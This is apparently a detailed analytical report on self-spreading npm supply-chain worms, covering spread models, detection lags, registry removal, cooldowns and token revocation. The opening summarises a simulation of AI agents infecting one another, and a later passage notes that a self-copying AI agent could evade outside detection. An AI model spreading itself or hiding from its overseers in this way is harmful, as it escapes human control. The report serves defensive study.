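*AgentWorm* (2026) applies the formula to a simulated network of AI agents that infect one another. Each infected agent meets five others per cycle, and the attack succeeds 40% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. The paper first gives R as 2.0 to 4.2, counting only the infections an agent causes in one cycle. It assumes that operators reset 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts about 20 cycles and R over the whole infection is 21 to 32. By the paper's formula, operators would have to reset about two thirds of infected agents per cycle to contain the worm if the agents use the most resistant model, and about four fifths if they use the least resistant. The worm's success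 rate varies between models by a factor of about two, while the assumed response time raises R by a factor of about eight to eleven.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The model uses the same b for every infection, but publishers differ enormously in reach. A huge number of projects use keyv, while docs-viewer was the only infected package in its scope. If the attackers' own 11 packages infected all seven organisations that the worm reached in the first hour, then the ordinary victims infected nobody during that time, and removing those 11 packages might have ended the outbreak. If the worm instead passed from Ornikar to Deliveroo and from there to OneReach, defenders would have had to stop every one of them. Both histories fit the published times and give the same b.

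Luck has a large effect on how fast a worm spreads while the outbreak is small. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm that picks its targets at random. After four hours the worm had reached 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but in the five fastest outbreaks it had reached at least 80%. They tested defences against unusually fast outbreaks, because a system designed for the average would fail regularly. ChainDrop's doubling time comes from one outbreak, and the same code released on another day could have spread much faster or slower.

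A worm also runs out of targets. The standard correction multiplies b by the share of targets that are still uninfected. If i is the infected share, it grows at the rate:

di/dt = b × i × (1 − i)

A worm's growth is close to exponential at first, then slows as more of its attempts land on machines it has already infected. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this curve to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Early in the outbreak, each infected server infected about 1.8 others per hour, which is close to ChainDrop's pace in its first hour. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. CAIDA, an internet measurement centre, found exponential growth between 11:00 and 16:30 UTC and attributes the later departure from the curve to the worm's built-in stopping time and to people repairing or isolating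 machines.

When Code Red became active again on 1 August, b had fallen to about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers by then, which made each attempt less likely to succeed. If the same holds for registry worms, halving the number of publishers with usable tokens would halve b and double the time defenders have to stop each infection.

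Copies can also duplicate each other's work. An early version of Code Red had a fault that made every copy try the same sequence of addresses, and it never spread far. When several infected machines at one company hold credentials for the same packages, only the first gives a registry worm access to new packages.

The model assumes that new infections arrive steadily, but ChainDrop's came in clusters. A credential for 141 packages exposes the users of all of them almost at once, while a credential for one package may expose hardly anyone. Estimates of b from short periods are therefore unreliable. The six organisations that the worm reached between 10:12 and 10:39 account for most of the difference between ChainDrop's first hour and its overall average.

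Installation also follows the working day to some extent. The infected keyv appeared in the late morning in Paris but before six in the morning in New York, when few developers there would have been installing packages. Pipelines that run at night weaken this effect, but a release in the middle of the American working day might have reached more machines with stored tokens. A registry worm's b therefore depends partly on when the attackers start.

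### How quickly, and how widely, defenders must act

Older worms could spread faster because they did not have to wait for anyone to install anything. Staniford and colleagues simulated a "Warhol worm" that probed 100 addresses a second, started from a list of 10,000 promising machines and avoided repeating its own searches. It infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. They calculated that a "flash worm", which starts with a list of almost every target, could finish in under 30 seconds. The 2003 worm Slammer grew until network bandwidth limited it, according to lecture slides from ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley.

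The prepared list helps because a worm's first infections take most of the time. Code Red took longer to reach its first 10,000 infections than to cause the hundreds of thousands that followed. An attacker who begins with a package as popular as keyv gets a similar head start because its users already fetch new versions.

A registry worm reaches machines much like what Staniford and colleagues called a contagion worm, which waits for ordinary traffic to carry it, for example from an infected website to its visitors and from them to other websites. A contagion worm spreads more slowly than a worm that searches for targets, but it is harder to detect because it creates no unusual pattern of connections. Installing an infected package likewise looks the same as installing a clean one. But publishing thousands of new versions in a morning is unusual, which gives the registry a signal that the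 designers of a contagion worm would have avoided.

Moore and colleagues asked how fast a defence would have to react to contain Code Red. They compared two methods under the ideal assumption that every machine on the internet took part. With blacklisting, defenders identify each infected machine and everyone else refuses its traffic. With content filtering, they identify the worm's code once and block every copy of it. They counted a method as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours.

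| Simulated worm | Goal | Blacklisting | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 10 probes a second | At most 1% infected | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Ten times faster | At most 10% infected | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

The 20-minute limit comes from the condition D < 1/b. With the paper's settings, an infected machine finds about three new victims an hour, so 1/b is 20 minutes. Blacklisting has to meet this limit for every newly infected machine. Defenders have six times as long with content filtering because it has to succeed only once. The worm can spread freely until the filter starts, and then it stops everywhere.

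Removing infected packages and revoking tokens one at a time resembles blacklisting, while rejecting any upload that contains the worm's file resembles content filtering. Every copy of ChainDrop carried an identical main file, so one signature would have matched all 444 packages. Zscaler reports that Miasma generated a different file for each infection, which defeats a filter that looks for exact copies. Moore and colleagues point out that content filtering works no better than blacklisting if every copy needs its own signature.

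A fast reaction is not enough if some routes remain open. When Moore and colleagues dropped the assumption that everyone took part, content filtering with a two-hour reaction time still kept Code Red infections below 5% if the 40 largest internet providers used it. When customer networks in three quarters of the internet's separately run networks did the filtering instead, the worm reached over 25% of vulnerable machines. Against a worm ten times faster, the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, even when they reacted in less than a second. Their filters covered almost 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but the worm could still spread through the rest.

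npm is a chokepoint for new package versions, and its coverage is closer to complete than those providers' was, but it doesn't control the start-up hooks that ChainDrop left in GitHub repositories.

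## How long does it take for someone to notice?

The longer a worm goes unnoticed, the less time defenders have to stop it. In the TanStack and ChainDrop outbreaks, security companies' software flagged infected packages within about six minutes, but the first public alarm took 29 and 43 minutes, respectively. In the September 2025 outbreak, it may have taken more than a day.

### From the first release to the first alarm

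StepSecurity's monitoring feed began flagging ChainDrop's releases at 09:40 UTC on 4 August 2026, five minutes after the infected version of keyv appeared. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes a similar alert from the company's own npm monitor, which reached its staff around "5:39 AM EST". That was about 09:39 UTC, four minutes after the keyv release, if "EST" was meant as daylight time, which applies in August. If it was meant literally, the alert came at about 10:39 UTC.

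Likhith dates the first public alarm to 10:17:44, when someone opened an issue, or public report, in the repository of another of the maintainer's projects. The report was marked urgent and already described a worm. According to StepSecurity's timeline, only 12 of the 444 infected packages had appeared by then, so an immediate and complete response could still have prevented 97% of them. But 43 minutes had passed since keyv's release, and at the worm's early pace defenders had only about half an hour to stop each infection.

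TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) gives comparable times for 11 May 2026. The malware published two batches of packages, at 19:20:39 and 19:26:14. At about 19:50, an outside researcher opened an issue with a technical analysis and a list of 14 of the 42 infected packages. The postmortem gives the lag as about 20 minutes, but in its own timeline the lag is 29 minutes from the first batch and 24 from the second. It also credits the report to two different people, a StepSecurity researcher in the summary and a GitHub user called carlini in the timeline.

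According to Appwrite, Socket says its scanner flagged every malicious TanStack version within six minutes of publication. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. A maintainer replied to the issue at about 20:00, and the team had checked all 295 of its packages by about 21:00.

The first Shai-Hulud worm took much longer to notice. ReversingLabs identifies the earliest known infected package as rxnt-authentication, published at 17:58:50 UTC on 14 September 2025. Semgrep's *Security Advisory* (2025) logs a report to the tinycolor project at 3:45 p.m. Pacific time the next day, almost 29 hours later. StepSecurity credits the discovery to the user franky47, who opened a GitHub issue. ReversingLabs detected the worm sometime on 15 September, so the true lag could be several hours shorter.

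Phoenix Security's *Shai Hulud* credits Daniel Pereira with the initial alert about the November 2025 outbreak. We don't have a reliable time for that alert, so we don't know how long after the start of the outbreak it came.

Formal advisories came later than the public alarms. OSV is a public database that security tools use to recognise flawed and malicious packages. OSV's *MAL-2025-47345* (2025), the entry for rxnt-authentication, appeared 31 hours after the infected release. OSV's *MAL-2026-3466* (2026), the entry for one of the TanStack packages, appeared after 4 hours and 22 minutes. A company whose tools relied on these entries alone would have had no protection until they were published.

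| Outbreak | Flagged by software | First known public alarm | Who raised it | OSV entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | – | About 29 hours | A user | 31 hours |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | – | – | Daniel Pereira | – |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Within 6 minutes | About 29 minutes | An outside researcher | 4 hours 22 minutes |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | About 5 minutes | 43 minutes | Someone posting in the project's repository | – |

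None of these public alarms came from npm, although its staff may already have been investigating. The lags in the table are much shorter in 2026, but three outbreaks are too few to show that detection has improved. The shorter lags may instead reflect the packages' popularity, since the September worm started in an obscure package, while TanStack and keyv have huge numbers of users.

The table also doesn't show how soon each victim notices its own infection. The TanStack attack hit Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, on 11 May, and outside investigators began searching its logs on 1 June. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) appeared in September, four months after the outbreak. It reports that someone used a token linked to the attack to copy private repositories from the security company CrowdSec.

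### A warning that stopped nothing

Datadog Security Labs found a warning about ChainDrop from before the first infected release. At 09:08:18, almost 27 minutes before keyv 6.0.0 appeared, someone using the maintainer's GitHub account commented on unexpected start-up hooks and downloader code in the project and wrote, "Do not merge or publish until the repository and credentials are investigated."

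The attackers were making the malicious changes from the same account. About five minutes after the warning, someone closed a proposed change from that account with a note saying it was going directly into the main branch. Datadog does not say who wrote the warning. The maintainer may have been competing with the attackers for control of the account, or an automated assistant may have posted under the maintainer's name.

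Anyone following the project would have seen the same account warn against the changes and make them. npm's staff had no particular reason to read comments there, and the release pipeline required no human approval for the new version. Counting the comment as the first alarm would give ChainDrop a detection lag of minus 27 minutes, even though the release went ahead as the attackers planned. To work, the warning had to reach someone outside the compromised account who could block the release or suspend the account.

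The public alarm at 10:17 had a similar weakness, because its author posted it in a repository that the attackers could control. Ten minutes later, the attackers released ecto, their last package. The researcher who found the TanStack infection also wrote directly to npm's security team, which could remove the packages whether or not the maintainers were awake.

### How scanners find an infected package

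Monitoring software can compare each new version of a package with the one before. Likhith compared keyv 6.0.0 with the test release that preceded it and found two new files and an edited settings file that now included an install script. The compiled library code was identical. A scanner can flag these changes without decoding the worm, since a storage library has little reason to start running a large, scrambled program during installation.

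A few malicious lines in a big, ordinary update would be harder to find by comparing versions, and a new package has no earlier version to compare with.

Another method is to run the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the code does. A sandbox can expose malware even if its code is scrambled, because scrambling doesn't change what the code does when it runs. But the malware must run during the test. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) identified a compromise of AsyncAPI's packages in which the malicious code ran when a program imported a package. A test that only installed the package would have missed it.

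Even when malware runs, one set of logs may capture only part of an attack. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) staged seven attacks and recorded them with 11 types of monitoring, such as logs of running processes and network traffic. The best single type captured less than 40% of the expected attack steps. Combining two types captured about 1.6 times as much, although the gain depended on the pair. These figures measure how much of an attack an investigator could reconstruct, not how many malicious packages a scanner would catch, since a scanner may need only one suspicious step to raise an alarm.

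Scanners can also look for unusual publishing, such as TanStack's burst of releases or ChainDrop's appearance in many unrelated organisations' packages in one morning. According to GitHub, the open-source community also investigates when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, because an attacker with a stolen token may have released the new version. Likhith calls this change the clearest warning sign in the March 2026 compromise of axios, a popular library for web requests. The keyv compromise lacked this sign because the attackers had used the project's own pipeline.

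### Why npm waits for a person

npm's own software scans every new version for malware. GitHub says that hundreds of the more than 30,000 packages published each day contain malicious code, and that a person confirms each detection before npm acts. Its reason is that even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

Suppose that npm receives 30,000 releases a day, 300 of them malicious, and a scanner catches all 300. With a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags 297 of the 29,700 harmless releases, so about half of its warnings are wrong. If npm removed everything the scanner flagged, it would take down over 100,000 legitimate releases a year, some of them urgent security fixes. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, the scanner would give about 30 wrong warnings a day, and about nine in ten of its warnings would be right.

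Checking the warnings is manageable. At ten minutes each, 597 warnings a day would take about 100 hours, which is a day's work for 12 or 13 people on eight-hour shifts. Delay is a bigger problem during an outbreak, because ChainDrop, at its average pace, could infect 20 more packages during one ten-minute review. Its 2,212 versions would also have added almost four days' worth of warnings to the queue in one morning, though reviewers could have handled most of them together because every copy contained the same main file.

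GitHub's argument is strongest against automatic removal. Holding a suspicious version for a few minutes while someone checks it would do much less harm to the maintainer of a legitimate release than removing it. If 300 releases a day were wrongly held, the harm would depend mostly on how quickly a reviewer approved them.

Security companies also have a reason to check a warning before they publish it, because readers may dismiss one that looks automated. In a forum discussion of the September 2025 outbreak, one programmer saw the words "AI detected potential malware", wrongly suspected that the whole report was fabricated and decided to ignore it. Socket's founder, posting as feross in *Active NPM supply chain attack*, replied that the company's researchers review such alerts. The delay between the scanners' first flags and the public alarms was over 20 minutes for TanStack and about 38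 minutes for ChainDrop, and such checks probably account for some of it.

### Campaigns that lasted for years

Some malicious packages stay on npm for months or years. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) describes MALFEX, a campaign that researchers attribute to one person. That person had published 12 packages since August 2023. Eight were malicious and installed remote-control programs and password stealers on Windows machines, but they did not spread by themselves.

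One package, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. It first appeared in July 2024 and was still available about 27 months later, on 7 October 2026, as were two of the other packages. Later that month, The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) reported another package linked to the campaign.

MALFEX was only partly hidden. The description of function-flag welcomed users on behalf of "the Malfex team" and named its owner. The package's install script was less obvious, at least in the latest version. It appeared to draw decorative text, but the name of one font triggered a hidden download. Another package, function-color, contained no malware itself but listed function-flag as a dependency, so a scan of its own files would have found nothing.

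The campaign lasted three years, but people may have noticed individual packages much sooner. Five of the eight packages were no longer available by October 2026, and someone may have noticed those long before researchers connected them.

MALFEX is not the only case. ITPro reported on ten npm packages with look-alike names that stayed available for over four months and had more than 9,900 downloads. Checkmarx linked an attacker who targeted cryptocurrency developers to malicious activity dating back to 2021 that went undetected at the time.

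### Do worms get caught because they are loud?

The table includes only outbreaks that somebody noticed, so its lags are probably shorter than those of registry worms in general. According to TanStack's postmortem, the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to spot. The team thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Collections of known malware may have the same bias. Tan and colleagues examined 16,272 malicious packages collected by the Open Source Security Foundation. Among those with a recorded trigger, 99.7% started their malicious code at installation or download. Attackers may prefer these triggers, but scanners also check for them, so malware with other triggers is more likely to be missing from the collection.

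A simple calculation shows why a worm's size matters. Suppose every infected package has a 1% chance of prompting an alarm, independently of the others. The chance that none of n packages does so is:

0.99ⁿ

The chance of escaping notice is 92% for eight packages, as in MALFEX, 37% for 100, and about 1% for ChainDrop's 444. A worm could lower its risk by infecting one package per victim and waiting between releases, but it would still have to stay small to avoid notice.

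The calculation overstates how much extra copies help detection, because a scanner that misses one copy will usually miss identical ones. The malware that returned to npm in September 2026 got past the registry's scan in four packages. More copies still mean more users who might notice something odd.

Popularity also complicates the comparison between MALFEX and ChainDrop. ChainDrop started in keyv, which usually gets more downloads in three minutes than the eight MALFEX packages got in three years. People may have noticed ChainDrop quickly because it released so many packages, because so many people use and watch keyv, or both. The September 2025 worm suggests that popularity matters a great deal. It also spread automatically, but people raised the alarm only after it had reached tinycolor, which gets over two million downloads a week.

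A registry worm must publish copies of itself to spread through the registry. Anyone can inspect these copies, and researchers who learn to recognise one can search for the rest. A long-running worm could therefore be discovered years later, as MALFEX was. An AI agent that copies itself between private machines would not have to publish anything, so outside researchers might have no copy to examine.

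The uncertainty matters to anyone who follows Elastic's advice to wait before adopting new versions, so that others have time to find the malicious ones. Waiting one day would have been enough to avoid the infected TanStack and keyv releases. One day might have been too short for rxnt-authentication, and no practical wait would have been long enough for function-flag.

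## What can a registry remove or block, and where does its reach end?

Once someone notices a worm, the registry can stop delivering infected versions and refuse new ones. It has no control over copies that have already left it, such as those on developers' machines, in company caches and in source code repositories.

### What the registries can do

A registry's powers come mainly from its contract with the people who publish there. Anyone who opens an npm account agrees to npm's terms, and its Acceptable Use Policies set out what a package may contain. The registry can therefore remove malware without a court order or the maintainer's consent. Not needing consent matters during an outbreak, because the maintainer may be asleep or the attacker may be using the maintainer's account.

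When npm removes an infected version, it also has to give users a clean one. It does this with the "latest" label, which marks the version to install when a user doesn't specify one. During the ChainDrop outbreak, the label on keyv moved back from version 6.0.0 to 5.6.0.

npm can also refuse an upload. On 28 July 2026, a week before ChainDrop, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan each new version before anyone could install it. Depending on the result, npm publishes the version, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. The scan usually delays a release by about five minutes, and by 15 minutes or more at busy times. A publisher can appeal against a block. If the finding is serious enough, GitHub may also act against the maintainer's account, which can stop the next infected version as well as the current one.

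Some legitimate packages, such as security-testing tools, look like malware to a scanner. Their maintainers must now declare this in the package, explain its purpose, and publish with two-factor authentication or trusted publishing. OpenSourceMalware, a site that documents malicious packages, objects in *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* that no attacker will fill in the declaration, so the extra work falls on honest researchers.

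PyPI's administrators can quarantine a project without deleting it. Quarantine hides the project from install programs and prevents its owners from changing it during an investigation. If the warning was false, the administrators can restore everything. Because a mistaken quarantine does less damage than a mistaken deletion, they can quarantine a project on weaker evidence than they would need to delete it.

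### What happened when npm used these powers

GitHub responded to the first Shai-Hulud worm by both removing packages and blocking uploads. It learned of the worm on 14 September 2025, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). That was a day before the first known public alarm. GitHub reports removing more than 500 packages, though this is probably a count of versions. It also blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the malware, and it credits this block with stopping the worm from copying itself. GitHub gave no times for either step, so its account doesn't show how quickly they worked.

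The response to ChainDrop is better documented. npm began removing infected versions at 10:39 UTC on 4 August 2026, about 21 minutes after the first public alarm and an hour after StepSecurity's software first flagged the outbreak. Likhith's timeline shows that some packages stayed infected much longer than others.

| Package | First infected version (UTC) | Clean again | Time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
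| cacheable-request | 10:11 | 10:39 | 28 minutes |
| keyv | 09:35 | About 11:15 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| A Picsart package | 10:37 | After 18:10 | More than 7½ hours |
| A Deliveroo package | 10:33 | After 18:10 | More than 7½ hours |

By 18:10, all 11 packages that the attackers had released themselves were clean, and npm was removing ServiceTitan's packages in bulk. Cleaning the attackers' packages first made sense because they were the most popular, but a package with few users can still infect a company that publishes a hundred others.

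Removal did not stop the worm from publishing. Of the 444 infected packages, 228 appeared after the burst at 10:39, when npm had already begun its removals. The worm also kept adding versions to packages it had already infected, so removing one infected version could leave another in its place. While analysing one infected package, Unit 42 noticed that a newer version had appeared six minutes later, and another 70 minutes after that.

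An upload block should have prevented most of this, since every copy contained the same main file. Either npm did not block that file until after 13:20, or the block failed. The scan GitHub announced the week before doesn't seem to have helped either. The worm's first package appeared about three minutes after keyv, less than the usual five-minute delay, so npm must have scanned keyv unusually quickly or not at all. OpenSourceMalware points out that GitHub's announcement gave no starting date, so the scan may not yet have been running.

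OpenSourceMalware supports scanning before release, because only the registry can do it and a package that nobody can install does no harm. It mainly doubts the scanner, because npm was already scanning every version before July and several worms spread anyway. It also says the five-minute delay contradicts GitHub's earlier statement that a person confirms every detection. That objection is weaker, because five minutes is the typical delay for all packages, most of which are harmless, and npm can hold a suspicious one for longer.

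GitHub's announcement included no figures on how much malware the scanner catches. OpenSourceMalware expected the scanner to catch at least the exact reuse of a known Shai-Hulud worm, but in September four packages containing the AntV malware got through. Woollacott reports that this malware's digital fingerprint had been public for months. OpenSourceMalware also says thousands of packages that credible researchers have reported as malicious are still on npm. If so, npm sometimes leaves up packages it has the power to remove, even after a warning.

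### Slowing a worm without recognising it

Other measures delay every new release, require a person's approval, or prevent new code from running automatically. They don't rely on a scanner to tell malware from ordinary code. GitHub introduced five such measures in 2026.

| Measure | Introduced | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing | May | Maintainers who turn it on |
| 72-hour read-only mode | June | High-impact npm accounts, automatically |
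| Three-day wait for Dependabot updates | July | Projects that use Dependabot, by default |
| Install scripts off by default | July | Anyone using npm 12 |
| npm firewall (preview) | October | GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers who set it up |

With staged publishing, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, as InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026) explains. A stolen publish token or a hijacked pipeline can add a version to the queue but can't release it. Staged publishing would probably have stopped keyv 6.0.0, because the attackers had the maintainer's GitHub account but would also have needed to approve the release on npm. It would have been just as useful against the worm's own releases, since someone at OneReach would have found 152 unexpected packages waiting for approval.

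The maintainer still has to notice that something is wrong, and could approve an expected release as a matter of routine even if an attacker has tampered with it. The measure is also voluntary for now, though GitHub's planned limits on tokens will force some publishers to use it from around January 2027.

When someone changes the email address on a high-impact npm account or logs in with a recovery code, the read-only mode stops the account from publishing for 72 hours so that the real owner has time to recover it. ChainDrop's attackers would not have triggered this, because they released keyv through the maintainer's GitHub account and did not touch the npm account.

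GitHub also runs the build pipelines that many projects use, and in June it restricted the route attackers had used to enter TanStack. Pipelines that handle outsiders' proposed changes are now more limited in how they can alter the cache they share with release pipelines.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, now waits until a version has been public for three days, except for security fixes. This wait would not have protected Backstage, whose tests installed the newest versions directly from npm. To cover such installs, the install program itself has to wait. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) reports that npm has offered an optional setting for this since February.

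### Why npm 12 did not stop ChainDrop

npm 12 should have been a serious obstacle to ChainDrop, which relied mainly on install scripts. When npm 12 skips an unapproved script, according to Socket, it prints a warning and finishes the installation, although a stricter setting can make it fail instead. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes a less obvious change. npm used to compile some packages' components automatically, even if the package had no install script. Earlier worms had used this to run their code, so npm 12 blocks it too.

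The new version also blocks dependencies from a Git repository or a web address unless the user allows them. This code never passes through the registry, so npm cannot scan or remove it. ChainDrop contained a routine for infecting OpenSearch's package with a dependency of this kind instead of an install script, though Unit 42 never saw the routine run.

ChainDrop nevertheless spread about four weeks after npm 12 came out. There are no good public figures for how many machines had upgraded by then, but most people get npm as part of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The long-term-support version of Node.js released on 3 August, the day before the outbreak, included npm 11.17.0. The newest line of Node.js had npm 11.18.0, and a release later in August included npm 11.19.0. These npm versions warned about the coming change but still ran install scripts.

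A developer who installed the latest Node.js on the morning of the outbreak was therefore still exposed, unless they had upgraded npm separately. npm's developers had foreseen this problem and had asked the Node.js release team to bring the new defaults to versions 24 and 26, which they said most people were using, instead of waiting for the next major version.

The technology blogger Robert notes that pnpm and Bun, two alternatives to npm's install program, had already been blocking install scripts since January 2025. Go and Java packages do not run code during installation, so their registries never needed such a change. A PyPI package can still run code during installation if it arrives as source, but most Python packages come ready-built and don't.

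The npm firewall combines several of these checks. The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) describes it as a gate between a company's machines and the public registry. Administrators can block versions that are too new, have a malware warning, suddenly add an install script, or lack the provenance attestation that earlier versions had.

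Two of these four checks would have stopped keyv 6.0.0 immediately, because the version had just added an install script and was only minutes old, and the firewall's default minimum age is one day. The attestation check would have let it through because its attestation was valid. The check for malware warnings would have blocked it only after GitHub had listed the version. The firewall protects only the machines that administrators have connected to it.

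### Does waiting still work if everyone waits?

A common objection to waiting periods, or cooldowns, is that they depend on somebody else installing new releases first. If everyone waits three days, the argument goes, nobody will discover the malware in that time, and then it will reach everyone at once.

Security companies discover malware too, not only victims. In the TanStack and ChainDrop outbreaks, their software flagged infected versions within about six minutes. These companies download new releases to examine them, and would keep doing so even if every ordinary user waited a week. After the November 2025 outbreak, Datadog argued in the blog post *Shai-Hulud 2.0* that a four-day wait would have avoided essentially every Shai-Hulud variant up to then.

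Not everyone has to wait, either. If a share c of the machines that could spread a worm are waiting, the earlier formula for the reproduction number becomes:

R = b × (1 − c) × D

Suppose defenders stop each infection after 100 minutes, which is how long the infected keyv was available. At ChainDrop's average pace of 0.7 new infections per hour, R would be about 1.2 with nobody waiting, and the outbreak would shrink if 15% of machines waited. At its early pace of two per hour, R would be about 3.3, and just over 70% would have to wait. This assumes machines that wait are as likely as others to hold a publishing credential. The same calculation applies to a worm that depends on install scripts, with c as the share of machines that block those scripts. Even people with old copies of npm therefore benefit when others upgrade.

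The objection is stronger for malware that scanners miss. A user raised the first known public alarm about the September 2025 worm, and MALFEX's function-flag package was available for over two years. If fewer people installed new versions early, users might take longer to notice malware like this. An attacker can also write code that stays inactive until the usual waiting period has passed, though a scanner may still recognise it before then. Publishing a clean version first and adding malware in an update would not help the attacker, because the update would have to wait too.

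The firewall and pnpm 11 use a one-day period, Dependabot uses three days, and the Rust programming language planned a default of seven days for its November release. Longer periods give scanners and researchers more time, but they also delay fixes for ordinary security flaws unless the tool exempts them, as Dependabot does.

### Copies on machines and in caches

When npm removes an infected version, machines that already installed it stay infected. Only their owners can clean them, and many don't know they need to. Expel's *Stories from the SOC* reports that the company was still handling cases from compromised packages weeks after Shai-Hulud 2.0 appeared. Build pipelines are easier to clean if each job runs on a fresh machine that the operator deletes afterwards, as Unit 42 recommends.

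The owner of an infected network can limit the damage by blocking its connections to the attackers. Backstage's test jobs stopped contacting ChainDrop's server after 10:40, and Likhith suggests npm's removals and StepSecurity's earlier block on the server's address as possible reasons. If the infection came from keyv, as Likhith thinks, the block seems more likely, because keyv stayed infected for another 35 minutes. The worm may still have run in later jobs without reaching its server.

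Copies can also survive in storage. Unit 42 examined a system where someone had moved the "latest" label back to a clean version, but the infected one remained in lock files, caches, mirrors and the disk images that build machines start from. If someone updates a project's lock file during an outbreak, the project keeps requesting the infected version. npm can remove that version, but a company's own mirror may still have a copy. The mirror's operator has to delete it, and the project's developers have to correct the lock file.

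### Other registries and source code

Some copies move to other registries automatically. A service called mvnpm repackages npm packages for Java programmers, and in November 2025 it copied an infected PostHog package into Maven Central, the main library of Java code. npm had no power to remove the package from there, and Java programmers who had never used npm could have installed it. Xygeni reports that Maven Central removed the infected files on 25 November, the day after the npm outbreak began, and started tightening its controls.

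An outbreak can also start on another registry. Eriksen's *Shai Hulud 2.0* dates the first spread of the November worm to 23:36 UTC on 23 November, when the attackers released a malicious extension for AsyncAPI on Open VSX. Only the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, could remove that extension. Registries can warn each other and share the fingerprints of known malware, but each has to remove the malware itself.

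Repository owners and GitHub have to deal with the start-up hooks that ChainDrop left in source code. Unit 42 lists five files that owners should delete. In the copy that Unit 42 analysed, only the VS Code hook worked, because the Claude Code hook started a loader that looked for the worm in the wrong folder. The makers of both tools could also limit what a newly downloaded project may run without permission.

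GitHub has an advantage here because it owns both npm and the site that hosts most of these repositories. It can remove infected packages from the registry, and hooks and stolen data from the site. All 453 repositories that Unit 42 had matched to ChainDrop were gone by the time it published its analysis. But GitHub cannot delete a copy that a developer has already downloaded, or a repository on another company's site.

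### Server addresses on a blockchain

The Ethereum contract that stored ChainDrop's server addresses is a small program that runs on the blockchain, so no hosting company can take it down. Likhith nevertheless calls it a target for takedown. Unit 42 found that the contract had only three functions. One let anyone read the list of addresses, and another let anyone read the owner's identity. The third let the owner change the list, so only someone with the owner's key could empty it.

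The attackers switched servers on the day of the outbreak. They registered the new web address at 15:15 UTC, and Unit 42 saw the first connection to it at 16:10. Within about 19 hours, Unit 42 had seen traffic involving victims on four continents. Infected machines were still active after npm had cleaned up most of the packages.

Other organisations could still interfere. The attackers bought their web addresses from ordinary registrars, which can suspend them, and routed traffic through Cloudflare, which can refuse to carry it. The worm also needed a public gateway to read Ethereum. Its list had about 60 gateways by Unit 42's count and 75 by Likhith's, so losing access to one would have made little difference. StepSecurity chose not to block the gateways for its customers because they also have many legitimate users.

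A public blockchain also has a disadvantage for attackers, because anyone can read the contract. Defenders who check it regularly can find a new address as soon as the worm can, then block it on their own networks and report it to the registrar. ChainDrop's backup method searched GitHub for a signed message containing another address. GitHub could remove such a message, but Unit 42 found that the attackers had not yet posted a valid one.

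### Copycats with the released code

Nobody can take back the worm code that appeared on GitHub in May 2026, so a new attacker can start another outbreak after a registry has ended the last one. Unit 42 could not tell whether ChainDrop came from TeamPCP or from another group that had adapted the public code.

Registries can use the same code to recognise close copies, although the September packages show that they don't always succeed. A copycat who changes the code enough can avoid an exact match, but the new worm will still need someone to install it and a publishing credential. Staged publishing, waiting periods and blocked install scripts interfere with installation or publishing however the code is written. Finding and prosecuting the people who use the code is a job for the police.

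## Does revoking stolen credentials stop a worm?

Once a registry revokes a stolen publish token, it rejects uploads made with that token, so a worm can no longer use it to spread. The registry can do this without finding the infected machine because it issued the token. The worm can still run on that machine and steal other secrets. The versions it has already published also stay available until someone removes them, and the worm may steal another token from the next person who installs one of them.

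To stop the worm by revoking tokens, the registry would have to revoke each token before the worm uses it, or revoke every token of the kind the worm needs. ChainDrop left almost no time for the first approach, because it published docs-viewer with a stolen token about three minutes after keyv appeared. Revoking every token of that kind has to succeed only once, like the content filtering that Moore and colleagues simulated, but it also interrupts a lot of legitimate publishing.

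### The mass revocation of 2018

npm revoked tokens on this scale in July 2018, after the compromise of eslint-scope. The malware in that package stole npm tokens. ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018) dates the malicious release to 10:40 UTC. A user reported it 37 minutes later, and npm removed it at 12:37.

npm took another six hours to invalidate the tokens. Its *Compromised version of eslint-scope published* (2018) records that at 16:42 npm was invalidating only tokens created since the start of the previous day. The malware took whatever token it found, regardless of age, so this would have missed many of the stolen ones. Half an hour later, npm decided to invalidate all tokens, then exempted those issued after 12:30 so that maintainers who had already replaced theirs would not have to do so again. It finished at 18:42.

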